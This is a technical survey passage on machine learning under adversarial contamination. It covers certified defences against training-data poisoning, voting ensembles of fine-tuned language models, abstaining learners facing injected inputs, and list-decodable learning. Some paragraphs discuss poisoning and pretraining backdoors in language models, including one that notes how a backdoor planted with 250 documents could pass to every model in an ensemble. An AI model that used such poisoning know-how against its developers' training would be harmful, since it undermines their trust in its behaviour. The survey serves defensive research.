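*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds all the parameter values that a given training procedure could reach under any allowed corruption, whereas votes and smoothing both change how the learner trains.

Neural networks learn in small steps. Each step computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the learner limits each example's gradient for one parameter to between −1 and 1, and the step size is 0.1. One corrupted example can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02, and the parameter by at most 0.002. The range of possible parameter values tends to grow with each step, because the next step could start from any value in the range and could include new corruption. If every combination of parameters within the final ranges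 gives the test input the same label, that label is stable.

Sosnin and colleagues call such a method sound, because it certifies only stable labels, but incomplete, because it may miss some of them. It can miss them because the final ranges can include combinations of parameters that no attack could produce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the approach because its bounds become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and because its evaluation covered only small networks. Sosnin and colleagues also offer tighter bounds that take more computation, and suggest combining their approach with voting.

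*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that is both sound and complete for unmodified training. The method turns certification into an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such problems can quickly become impractical to solve. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method that relied on them could handle only a few hundred training examples.

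Most certificates also assume that the adversary corrupts the data before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that keeps learning from user feedback while the adversary watches and adapts. It bounds the average damage over time rather than the change in one label. So far, the bound can be computed only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers.

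### The exact budget for linear classifiers

An exact budget that covers every possible training procedure is hard to compute, even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of training labels an adversary must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives a test input the label the adversary wants. This number equals the fewest training mistakes made by any linear classifier that gives the input that label. A robustly-reliable learner needs the same number to certify that its predictions are correct.

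Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number is below a given value is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist. They start from a known hard problem, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. They then turn each network into a training set where changing a label corresponds to choosing a point.

They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training set, find the exact number for each small part and add the numbers up. This is valid because any classifier that gives the wanted label must make at least that many mistakes in each part. For the upper bound, they force the wanted label by adding copies of the test input to the training set, as robustly-reliable learners do. However, they train an ordinary classifier and count its mistakes on the original data.

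On 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1 to 31 percent of the training examples. In one case, changing two labels out of more than a thousand made a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were often close to zero. On census data, the median lower bound was zero, although 5 percent of test inputs had one above 500. For many inputs, the method can therefore show that an attack of a certain size exists but can't certify protection against much smaller ones.

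The upper bound also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work, because the learner may pick a different classifier. On the digit dataset, changing the labels the method found produced the answer the attacker wanted only 17 percent of the time on average, but it nearly always did on several text datasets.

### Votes among language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so several models can vote on each token as if it were a label. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out that each token depends on the ones before it, so a passage is only as stable as its least stable token.

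They also certify that an adversary can't produce a particular harmful output, since many changes in wording are harmless. Suppose "fox" is the only harmful answer in the vote of 31 for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 5 for "fox". The adversary has to move at least 13 votes from "cat" to "fox" to reach a tie at 18, compared with nine votes from "cat" to "dog" to make "dog" win.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of how to use software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median budget against switching to another valid tool call was 249 examples, almost the maximum of 250. The vote chose the right tool for 67 percent of requests, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. The budget measures how stable the vote is, so a wrong tool call can have a high budget too.

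Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models in parallel would remove the delay but would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the rest of the computation and made answers about six times faster, but it reduced the median budget to 163 and accuracy to 54 percent.

Longer text is harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three models on it. On average, the simple vote certified about the first six tokens of an answer against one corrupted example, and half a token or less against nine. Run-Off Election did much better. For example, it raised the share of prompts with a stable first token under nine corruptions from 9.6 to 42.4 percent for Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google.

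Voting also reduced the success of a practical attack that corrupted 10 percent of the preference data. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9 percent of the time, and voting cut this to 5.7 percent. Corrupting 10 percent of the data is far more than any of these certificates cover, so a different attack of the same size could succeed more often.

Ghitu and Wicker leave backdoors with triggers as an open problem. A budget computed for an ordinary prompt doesn't apply to the same prompt with a trigger added. Their certificates also cover only the data used for fine-tuning. Similarly, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies models that learn a new task from a few labelled examples, but only against corruption of those examples.

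All 500 tool-using models started from the same pretrained model. If an adversary had planted a backdoor during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents, every model could inherit it, and all 500 might vote for the adversary's answer. To extend the certificate to pretraining, a developer would have to train each model from scratch on a separate part of the pretraining text.

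## Abstaining when injected examples arrive in a stream

The certificates described so far all hold only up to a certain number of corrupted examples. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner can withstand any number of added examples, provided that they are correctly labeled and the learner is not penalized for abstaining on them.

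In their model, inputs arrive one at a time for T rounds. Before the first round, the adversary fixes the true rule, which belongs to the hypothesis class, and the probability distribution of the clean inputs. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If it injects one, it can choose any input it likes. Otherwise, the input is a fresh random draw from the clean distribution.
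3. The learner gives a label or abstains, without knowing whether the input is clean.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

A wrong label counts as a mistake on any input, whether clean or injected. An abstention counts as an error only on a clean input, where it is called a false abstention. The learner never finds out which of its abstentions were false. The adversary must decide whether to inject an example before it sees the clean draw, since otherwise it could let through only the clean inputs that are hard to label.

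In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) motivate letting a learner abstain on injected inputs without penalty with the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts the work early. A wrong guess wastes time, while abstaining means waiting for the answer, as a processor that never guesses would do. Abstaining therefore loses nothing on a malicious program, but it gives up the speed-up on ordinary ones.

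### Thresholds with and without abstention

Suppose a learner must label every input, and the labels so far place the threshold somewhere between 10 and 11. The adversary injects the midpoint of that range. If the true threshold is equally likely to lie on either side, any answer is wrong half the time. The correct label then halves the range, and the adversary injects the new midpoint. The adversary can repeat this forever, so 10,000 injected inputs cause about 5,000 mistakes, even though thresholds have VC dimension 1 and all the labels are correct.

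A learner that can abstain avoids these mistakes by labelling an input only when all the thresholds that fit the data agree on it. The adversary can make it abstain on every injected input, but those abstentions are not penalized, and each correct label can only narrow the range where the thresholds disagree.

False abstentions are rare because clean inputs arrive in random order. Among the first n clean inputs, only the largest negative and the smallest positive could have fallen in the undecided range if they had come last. The chance that the latest clean input is one of these two is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 clean rounds, these chances add up to at most about 19 expected false abstentions. If abstentions on injected inputs also counted as errors, the adversary could keep injecting midpoints, and the number of errors would again grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

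For most other classes, abstaining whenever the fitting rules disagree is too cautious. Suppose the class contains every range of the form "positive between s and t", and all inputs so far have been negative. Any new input could lie in a tiny positive range that the earlier inputs missed, so the learner would abstain every time. It does better to guess "negative" for an input between two negative ones, which risks one mistake but avoids an unlimited number of false abstentions. If a guess is wrong, the learner has found the range, and only the gaps at its two ends remain undecided.

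### When the learner knows the clean distribution

For a general class of rules, the learner can decide when to risk a mistake by measuring how much uncertainty remains about the true rule. Let V be the set of rules that are still possible, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. For example, ρ₁(V) is the share of clean inputs on which rules in V disagree. The learner must know the clean distribution to calculate these probabilities.

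Goel and colleagues track one of them at a time, starting with k = d, where d is the VC dimension, and moving down a level whenever the current probability becomes small enough. Their learner makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d expected false abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues improve on this by combining all levels in one number, the weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V)

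The user chooses the weight β. For each input, the learner does the following:

1. It calculates the potential that would remain if the label were negative, and the potential that would remain if it were positive.
2. If both are above three quarters of the current potential, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it gives the label that would leave the larger potential.
4. If that label is wrong, it discards all the rules that gave it.

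Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the class contains the thresholds in that range, and β is 10,000. At the start, every input is undecided, so the potential is 10,001. If the first input is 13, a positive label would leave the thresholds below 13, with 65 percent of inputs undecided and a potential of 6,501. A negative label would leave a potential of 3,501. Because 3,501 is less than three quarters of 10,001, the learner answers "positive". If that answer is wrong, the negative label rules out most of the thresholds.

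Much later, the undecided share may have fallen to 1 in 20,000, which makes the potential 1.5. An input in the middle of the undecided range would reduce the potential to 1.25 with either label. This is above the threshold of 1.125, three quarters of 1.5, so the learner abstains. It would now learn little from a mistake, and clean inputs rarely fall in that range.

The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, because the true rule always remains in V. The learner predicts the label with the larger potential, so a mistake leaves the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of the previous value. The learner therefore makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes, whatever the adversary injects.

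The limit on false abstentions comes from comparing the two possible labels of an input x. If the rules in V that make x negative can label k other inputs in every way, and so can the rules that make x positive, then V can label all k + 1 inputs in every way. Summing over all levels shows that the two remaining potentials together exceed Θ(V) by at most a term that measures how often x extends a set that V can label in every way.

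When x is a fresh clean input, the probability of extending a set of k inputs is on average ρₖ₊₁. The extra term weights this probability by βᵏ and the potential weights it by βᵏ⁺¹, so the extra term averages at most Θ(V)/β. The learner abstains only if the two potentials add up to more than 1.5 Θ(V), which requires the extra term to exceed Θ(V)/2. Since the extra term is non-negative, this happens with probability at most 2/β by Markov's inequality. Over T rounds, the expected number of false abstentions is at most 2T/β.

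For VC dimension 1 and 10,000 rounds, setting β to 10,000 gives at most 32 mistakes and two expected false abstentions. Setting β to 1,000 lowers the limit on mistakes to 24 but raises the limit on expected false abstentions to 20. For VC dimension 10 with β at 10,000, the limit on mistakes is 320 and the limit on expected false abstentions is still two.

Knowing the clean distribution is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel point out that the learner needs exact answers to questions about this distribution, and that the number of samples needed to estimate those answers in the obvious way could grow like T raised to a multiple of d.

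### When the clean distribution is unknown

Without this knowledge, a learner can't always keep the number of errors so low, even at VC dimension 1. Edelman and Goel prove this with a tree in which each rule labels the points on one path down from the root as positive and all other points as negative.

For 10,000 rounds, the adversary splits the stream into 100 blocks of 100 inputs. In the first block, the inputs are drawn at random from the root's 100 children, only one of which is on the true path and so is positive. In the second block, they are drawn from that child's 100 children, and so on down the tree. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and injects the inputs in all the others.

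Until a block's positive child appears, labeling a new child has at least a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and abstaining has a 1 percent chance of being a false abstention because one block in 100 is clean. The learner faces this choice in a fixed share of the rounds, so its total error is of order 100, or √T in general. A learner that knew the clean distribution could abstain in the other 99 blocks without penalty.

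In 2023, Goel and colleagues had already come within a logarithmic factor of √T for classes of VC dimension 1. They had a similar result for axis-aligned rectangles (boxes with sides parallel to the axes), but their analysis didn't extend to other classes. In February 2026, Edelman and Goel, who also proved the lower bound, covered linear classifiers in the plane. The same month, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* covered every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Their method runs many candidate learners, each relying on a different selection of past examples, one of which contains only clean examples. Nobody knows which selection that is, so the method combines the answers of all the learners.

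Their errors grow more slowly than the stream, but the bound helps only with long streams. At 10,000 rounds, the logarithmic factor alone multiplies the limit on false abstentions by about 40, which makes the limit larger than the number of rounds.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap later in 2026, again for injections fixed in advance. The table leaves out constants and, except in the last row, logarithmic factors. The user chooses the exponent a, between 0 and 1, to trade mistakes against false abstentions.

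| Source | Classes | Injections | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | May react to the stream | Tᵃ | T¹⁻ᵃ |
| Edelman and Goel | Linear classifiers in the plane | May react to the stream | T²ᐟ³ | T²ᐟ³ |
| Yu and Blanchard | Any finite VC dimension d | Fixed in advance | T³ᵃ, for a up to 1/3 | d²T¹⁻ᵃ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any finite VC dimension d | Fixed in advance | Tᵃ | dT¹⁻ᵃ |
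| Blanchard and colleagues | Linear classifiers in p dimensions | May react to the stream | Tᵃ + p⁵ log⁵ T | p⁵T¹⁻ᵃ log⁵ T |

The fourth row can't be improved in general. For every d and every a below 1, there is a class of VC dimension d on which any learner makes at least on the order of Tᵃ mistakes or dT¹⁻ᵃ false abstentions (or T, if that is smaller). The best balance of the two is of order √(dT). Some classes are much easier. For thresholds, the simple abstaining learner makes no mistakes and about 2 log T false abstentions, without knowing the clean distribution.

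To reach the bound, Blanchard and colleagues replace the unknown probabilities with a count over past examples. A set of past inputs is free if the class could label them in every possible way while still fitting all the other labels seen so far. The new potential is the sum of βᵏ over all free sets, where k is the number of inputs in the set and β is now well below 1. The empty set is always free and contributes 1.

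In the twenty-point example, only 10 and 11 are free on their own, and they are not free together, so the potential is 1 + 2β. If 10.7 arrives, the potential stays at 1 + 2β with either label, and the learner abstains. In the tree, every negative child seen so far is free until the positive one appears, because the path could have run through it. With β = 0.01, the learner abstains on the first few dozen children. After that, it guesses "negative" for each new child, since a wrong guess would settle the labels of all the earlier ones. The adversary therefore needs dozens of rounds to cause each mistake.

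This potential doesn't estimate anything about the clean distribution. An estimate would have to divide the number of free inputs by the total number of inputs, and an adversary could drive that fraction toward zero by injecting many copies of one example.

Each new example multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β, while each mistake reduces it to at most three quarters of its previous value. For β = 0.01, these bounds allow at most 334 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

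The limit on false abstentions again uses the random order of the clean inputs. For VC dimension 1, at most 206 examples in any history would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. The i-th clean input is one of them with probability at most 206/i, so the expected number of false abstentions over 10,000 clean rounds is at most about 1,000. These figures are for a simpler version of the method; the full version gives older examples more weight, which removes a factor of log T.

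The learner also doesn't need to see the correct label after an abstention. Another version of the method uses only the labels of its mistakes and achieves almost the same bounds.

These limits apply to totals over the stream, so they don't rule out an error on any particular input. Without abstention, an adversary who adds correctly labelled examples can make a learner of linear classifiers fail on a chosen test input, even in two dimensions. Edelman and Goel explain that this is compatible with their bound, because an adversary who uses many injections against one clean input adds only one error to the total.

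### Injections that react to the stream

The argument about random order fails if the adversary chooses its injections in response to earlier clean inputs. Swapping two clean inputs would then change the injected ones that follow, so the learner would no longer see the same inputs in a different order.

Blanchard and colleagues avoid this for classes with a finite reduction dimension. A class has this property if the number of different rules that can remain on any n inputs, after a limited number of labels are fixed, grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Linear classifiers have this property. As in the method of Yu and Blanchard, the learner combines many candidates, one of which relies only on clean inputs. The learner lowers a candidate's weight when the candidate's label is wrong and raises the weight when the candidate gives a label on a round where the combined learner abstains.

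The resulting bound depends on T in nearly the same way as the bound for fixed injections, but its other factors are very large. For linear classifiers in the plane and 10,000 rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is about two million, far more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is vacuous for a stream of that length.

It remains open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary when the clean distribution is unknown. Calculating the potentials is also slow, typically taking time exponential in the VC dimension.

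### Adversarial test inputs in a batch

If the learner has a separate training set and can wait for all the test inputs before labelling any, it can examine them as a group. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defined PQ learning for this case. The learner gets n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from any other distribution Q. It must rarely mislabel inputs from Q and rarely abstain on inputs from P. It isn't penalized for abstaining on inputs that P would hardly ever produce, much as it isn't penalized for abstaining on injected inputs in the stream.

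Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such classifier.

Suppose the class contains ranges, the training set is the twenty-point example, and h is "positive between 10.5 and 30". If 40 of 100 test inputs lie near 25, the range from 10.5 to 20.5 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h on all 40, so Rejectron abstains on them. If only one test input lies near 25 and ε is 5 percent, Rejectron labels it "positive", which adds at most one error in 100.

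When the search ends, at most a share ε of the test inputs can have wrong labels, because otherwise the true rule would itself meet the search criteria. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, and it stops after at most 1/ε rounds, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from P either. These guarantees hold even if the adversary knows h and fills the test set with copies of one input that h gets wrong. A learner that chooses where to abstain before it sees the test inputs can't defend against that attack.

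Both rates are of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. Over n test inputs, this amounts to about √(dn) errors, the same growth rate as the √(dT) for streams. The guarantee is modest at ordinary sample sizes. For VC dimension 1, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, it allows up to 19 percent errors on Q and 9.5 percent abstentions on P, with 99 percent confidence.

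If every abstention incurs the same loss c, as in Chow's rule, the learner can weigh abstentions directly against errors. Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD (out-of-distribution) test examples* (2021), choose the abstentions that minimise the worst-case loss over all rules that fit the training data. The learner can calculate this worst case without knowing P, Q or the true rule.

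If the adversary replaces a share s of the test inputs, the average loss is at most cs plus a term of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This is about as good as if the learner had been told which inputs were replaced. With c = 0.2, replacing 10 percent of the inputs adds at most 2 percentage points to the loss. But the loss from abstaining now grows with every input the adversary replaces, whereas in PQ learning and in the stream the adversary can add any number of inputs without increasing it.

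### If injected labels can be false

The learners for streams rely on every label being correct. As in the twenty-point example, a single false label can make the simple abstaining learner give wrong answers or leave it with no threshold that fits the data. The limits on mistakes for the potential-based learners also assume that the true rule always fits the labels.

No other learner could withstand an unlimited number of false labels. Suppose all inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 20, with half labeled by the threshold 10.5 and half by 14.5. Either half could be the clean one. For the 20 percent of inputs between the two thresholds, any label is wrong in one of the two cases, and an abstention is false half the time. Any learner therefore makes at least 1,000 errors in 10,000 rounds in one of the cases, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

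Limiting the number of false labels restores the guarantee for thresholds. If the adversary can inject at most k false labels, the learner can keep every threshold that contradicts at most k labels and abstain when those thresholds disagree, as robustly-reliable learners do. It then makes no mistakes, and it can wrongly abstain on a clean input only if that input is among the k + 1 nearest to the true threshold on its side. With k = 5, the expected number of false abstentions in 10,000 rounds is less than 100.

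Goel and colleagues leave the problem of false labels open for general classes, even when labels are wrong only at random. Edelman and Goel mention that Heinzler obtained results in 2025 for the agnostic version of the model, in which no rule has to fit all the labels.

More is known about PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class disagrees with up to a share η of the labels in both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee error and abstention rates that are both below √(η/8). If η is 1 percent, that bound is about 3.5 percent, several times the error of the best rule. Random label errors do less harm. Rejectron still works if each training label is wrong with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below a fixed limit under one half, though it needs on the order of n² additional training examples.

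## Lists of classifiers when most of the data may be adversarial

Unlimited injections into a stream were harmless only because the injected examples had correct labels. If most training examples may have false labels, the adversary can construct a second dataset as plausible as the genuine one, and no learner can tell which is genuine. A learner may still be able to return a short list of classifiers that includes an accurate one.

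The idea comes from coding theory, the study of sending messages over unreliable channels. A sender can protect one bit by repeating it four times, as 0000 or 1111. If the channel flips at most one of the four, the receiver can always recover the message. If it can flip two, the received word 0011 could have come from either. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) traces list decoding to Elias in 1957 and Wozencraft in 1958, who let the decoder return every message that could have led to the received word. With good codes, such lists are useful even at very high error rates. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) relies on binary codes that can be list-decoded efficiently when the fraction of wrong bits is any fixed amount below one half.

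Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea to clustering in 2008. A collection of articles can be sorted sensibly by topic or by author, so a clustering algorithm may do better to return a few groupings, one of them good, than to guess which one the user wants. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, then applied it to data of which only a share α is genuine. They study two kinds of learning:

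- In list-decodable learning, an efficient algorithm returns at most m answers, and at least one of them has error at most ε.
- In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives a few trusted examples from the genuine distribution and returns a single answer.

### Three sources, one of them genuine

In the earlier example, the inputs 1 to 20 were labelled three times, by the thresholds 5.5, 10.5 and 15.5. This time the learner knows which of three sources supplied each label, but still not which source is genuine. All three thresholds label 17.5 positive, but they disagree on 7.5, which the first labels positive and the other two label negative.

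If the list must contain a classifier that mislabels at most 10 percent of the twenty inputs, it needs three entries. Any two of the thresholds disagree on at least five inputs, so a classifier that makes at most two mistakes under one threshold makes at least three under each of the others. If the limit is 15 percent, two entries are enough. One can be the threshold 8.5, which makes three mistakes if the true threshold is 5.5 and two if it is 10.5. The other can be 15.5.

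The same argument works for any α. An adversary who controls the rest of the data can create about 1/α − 1 fake sources, each as large as the genuine one. If the rules of all these sources, including the genuine one, differ enough, no classifier is accurate for two of them, so the list needs about 1/α entries. When every source labels all the inputs and the learner can tell the sources apart, 1/α entries are also enough, because the learner can list one classifier per source.

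As before, two well-chosen trusted labels are enough to find the true threshold. It usually takes more if the inputs are drawn at random. If the true threshold is 10.5, the learner needs trusted labels for one input from 6 to 10 and one from 11 to 15, and it takes 13 random draws from the twenty inputs to get both with 95 percent probability.

In general, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to choose among m answers to grow only with the logarithm of m. They also give a rough way to replace trusted examples with a list of classifiers. If k trusted examples are enough to learn a rule, the learner can instead train on k untrusted examples drawn at random and repeat this about (1/α)ᵏ times. One of the draws will probably contain only genuine examples. But with α = 1/3 and k = 10, the list has about 59,000 classifiers.

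### Short lists for averages

Charikar and colleagues get much shorter lists for problems in which genuine examples resemble one another. Their main example is estimating the mean of points in d dimensions when the genuine points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Given at least d/α points in total, the algorithm returns on the order of 1/α candidates, one of which is within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. Ignoring the constant, this distance is about 5.5σ for α = 10 percent in any number of dimensions. By comparison, a single genuine point in 10,000 dimensions may be 100σ from the mean. If at least 51 percent of the points are genuine, one candidate is enough.

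The algorithm has three stages:

1. It gives every example its own estimate of the answer, and fits all the estimates together with a penalty on the size of the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. An adversarial example can affect the estimate of a genuine one only by changing this ellipsoid.
2. It checks whether an average of many other estimates fits each example nearly as well as the example's own estimate does. A genuine example has many others like it, so it passes. The algorithm gives less weight to the examples that fail and returns to the first stage, until the ellipsoid is small.
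3. It groups nearby estimates into clusters and repeats the process within each one. At the end, it returns the centre of every separate cluster that holds nearly αn of the n estimates.

Fake points close to the genuine ones hardly move the estimate, and fake points far away end up in clusters of their own. Each cluster needs nearly αn members, so there can be only about 1/α clusters.

A list this short has limited accuracy. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that an algorithm can reach any error ε if the list can have exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)) candidates. If the hidden constant is 1 and α is 10 percent, the list has about 200 candidates for ε = 1 and 1.6 billion for ε = 0.5. Its length still doesn't depend on the dimension, but the number of examples needed is exponential in the length.

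The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues also covers linear classifiers, but they call the resulting bound "essentially vacuous". The bound on excess loss is of order 1/√α, which is at least 1, while a classifier that gives both labels equal probability on every input has a loss of about 0.69.

### Why unmarked yes-or-no labels defeat the list

When α is at most one half, no analysis could give a useful bound for classifiers with two labels. Suppose the adversary copies each of the twenty genuine examples and gives the copy the opposite label. The training set then has forty examples, with every input from 1 to 20 appearing once as positive and once as negative. Every possible threshold leads to this same training set, so a learner can't infer anything about the true rule from it. If α is below one half, the adversary can use its remaining examples to add more pairs that have the same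 input but opposite labels.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) states this limit as a special case of a more general observation. If half of the sources are reliable and each source labels one item, the other half can make every item's labels look like fair coin tosses.

A list that is guaranteed to work must then contain an accurate classifier for every rule in the hypothesis class. Suppose the rules are thresholds on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 20, and an accurate classifier may be wrong on up to 5 percent of inputs. The ten thresholds 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 form such a list, and no shorter list works. The learner could write down this list before seeing any labels, so the untrusted labels don't help. They don't reduce the number of trusted labels the learner needs either.

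The three-source example avoided this problem because each label came with its source. If the learner pools the sixty labels without their sources, each input from 6 to 15 has both labels. The genuine threshold could then be any of eleven, from 5.5 to 15.5, instead of any of three.

Some positive results for classifiers are consistent with the obstacle because they allow long lists. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) reviews robust list learning of sparse linear classifiers, which use only a few of the d available features, for any fraction α of genuine data. Its definition lets the list grow polynomially with d as well as with 1/α, and such a list can be long enough to cover the class. For example, suppose the true rule uses two of 100 features, its boundary passes through the origin and the inputs have no preferred direction.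 There are 4,950 pairs of features, and taking 20 evenly spaced directions for each pair gives about 99,000 classifiers. At least one of them has an error of at most 5 percent, and building the list again requires no labels.

### Several labels from each source

The more possible labels there are, the more false data the adversary needs to hide the correct one. If there are q labels, it needs q − 1 false copies of each genuine example to make all the labels equally common, and it can do this only if α is at most 1/q. A source that gives yes-or-no answers about r items at once in effect gives one label with 2ʳ possible values.

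Meister and Valiant prove that this grouping lowers the limit on α. In their model, each of many reviewers rates a random set of r out of n items as good or bad, and a share α of the reviewers is reliable. If reliable reviewers make no mistakes, a fixed number of trusted ratings is enough to recover nearly all the true ratings as long as α is above 1/2ʳ. With ten ratings per reviewer, that limit is one reliable reviewer in 1,024. If reliable reviewers get each rating wrong with probability p, the limit is 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ, or about one in 357 for ten ratings and p = 10 percent. At the limit, unreliable reviewers can again make the reviewers' ratings completely uninformative.

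The case r = 2 shows why this works. Reviewers who rated the same two items can give four pairs of ratings: good-good, good-bad, bad-good and bad-bad. If more than a quarter of the reviewers are reliable, the true pair makes up more than a quarter of the answers. The four pairs can't all exceed a quarter, so the learner can rule out at least one for every two items. The remaining assignments of ratings to all the items have VC dimension at most r. By a theorem of Haussler, a collection of at most e(r + 1)(2e/ε)ʳ assignments includes one that agrees with the true ratings on all but a share ε of the items. This bound doesn't depend on n, so the number of trusted ratings needed to choose among the assignments doesn't either.

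In one example, the only pairs that remain are good-good and bad-bad, so either all n items are good or all are bad, and one trusted rating is enough to determine which.

The unreliable reviewers needn't be malicious. Meister and Valiant suggest that a company could use an old survey of all its customers to learn what students prefer, even if the survey didn't record who was a student. It would only have to ask some students about a fixed number of randomly chosen products. But with n products and r ratings per reviewer, the method needs on the order of nʳ reviewers. For 1,000 products, that is about a million reviewers with two ratings each, or a billion with three.

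*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) lets the learner choose which inputs to send to paid workers and which to a trusted expert. Even honest workers may make mistakes. When 80 percent of the workers are adversarial, the number of questions to the expert still stays constant, and the number of labels bought from the crowd is only a constant multiple of the number needed to learn from clean data.

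### Numerical labels

In linear regression, each label is a number that the learner models as a weighted sum of the input's features. An adversary can't cancel a label by adding its opposite, because infinitely many other values are possible. Cheraghchi and colleagues report that Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) and Raghavendra and Yau (2020) independently found algorithms for list-decodable linear regression when only a minority of examples are genuine.

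Even with numerical labels, a short list requires an assumption about the inputs. Suppose there are 20 features, each input has exactly one switched on, and half of the data are genuine. Each label then gives the weight of one feature. The adversary can add one rival value for every weight, which leaves two candidates for each feature and 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If some entry on the list must have at most one wrong weight, and so be wrong on at most 5 percent of inputs, each entry covers only 21 combinations and the list needs about 50,000 entries. If the genuine source and the adversary had each given all 20 weights together, two entries would be enough.

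Inputs that mix all the features, such as normally distributed ones, have a similar effect to grouping. Given enough data, the learner can look for groups of αn examples that one set of weights fits and whose inputs look normally distributed. If two groups have different weights, both sets of weights must give the same answer on every input the groups share. Different weights almost never give the same answer on a normally distributed input, so the groups can hardly overlap, and there can be only about 1/α of them. Searching all possible groups would take far too long, so a practical algorithm needs a faster method.

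Some problems may have no efficient algorithm. Charikar and colleagues point out that an efficient list decoder can also separate mixtures of several populations, by treating each population in turn as the genuine data. Researchers believe some versions of this separation problem are computationally hard. Learning linear classifiers with arbitrary inputs is NP-hard for any α below 1.

### Correct labels with errors in every input

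In all these examples, the adversary left some of the data untouched. Cheraghchi and colleagues instead study data in which every label is correct but nearly every input contains errors. Each input is a row of yes-or-no attributes, and random noise flips each attribute with its own unknown probability.

This can make the true rule impossible to identify, even with two attributes. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when test A is positive. Test B agrees with test A 90 percent of the time, and clerks record B correctly but flip 10 percent of A's results. Each recorded result matches the disease 90 percent of the time, and the two mismatches are independent. The records would look the same if the disease depended on B and the clerks flipped B's results instead. A list with both rules is certain to include the true one.

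If the rule depends on many attributes and each has such a double, the possibilities multiply. Cheraghchi and colleagues prove that the list must then grow exponentially with the number of attributes for parities, which test whether an odd number of chosen attributes are "yes", and for majorities of chosen attributes. For conjunctions, which require all k chosen attributes to be "yes", the list can grow exponentially with k. These bounds apply whatever form the classifiers on the list take.

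They do give an algorithm for conjunctions of a few attributes, but it assumes that the true attributes are independent within small groups. This assumption excludes doubles such as A and B. Whether short conjunctions remain list-learnable without it is an open question.

### One classifier from heavily contaminated data

The newest result for linear classifiers and their combinations gives a single classifier instead of a list, with a guarantee that weakens as the adversary adds more contradictory labels. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) let the adversary add any number of examples but remove none. They bound their classifier's error by taking the fewest mistakes that any rule in the class makes on the whole training set, dividing by the number of genuine examples, and adding ε.

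Suppose there are 1,000 genuine examples and the adversary adds 9,000. If the best rule makes 50 mistakes on all 10,000, the error is guaranteed to be at most 5 percent plus ε, although 90 percent of the data came from the adversary. But if the adversary adds a copy of each genuine example with the opposite label, every rule makes at least 1,000 mistakes and the bound reaches 100 percent. For the sixty pooled labels of the three sources, the best threshold is 10.5, which makes ten mistakes. Dividing by the twenty genuine examples gives a bound of 50 percent.

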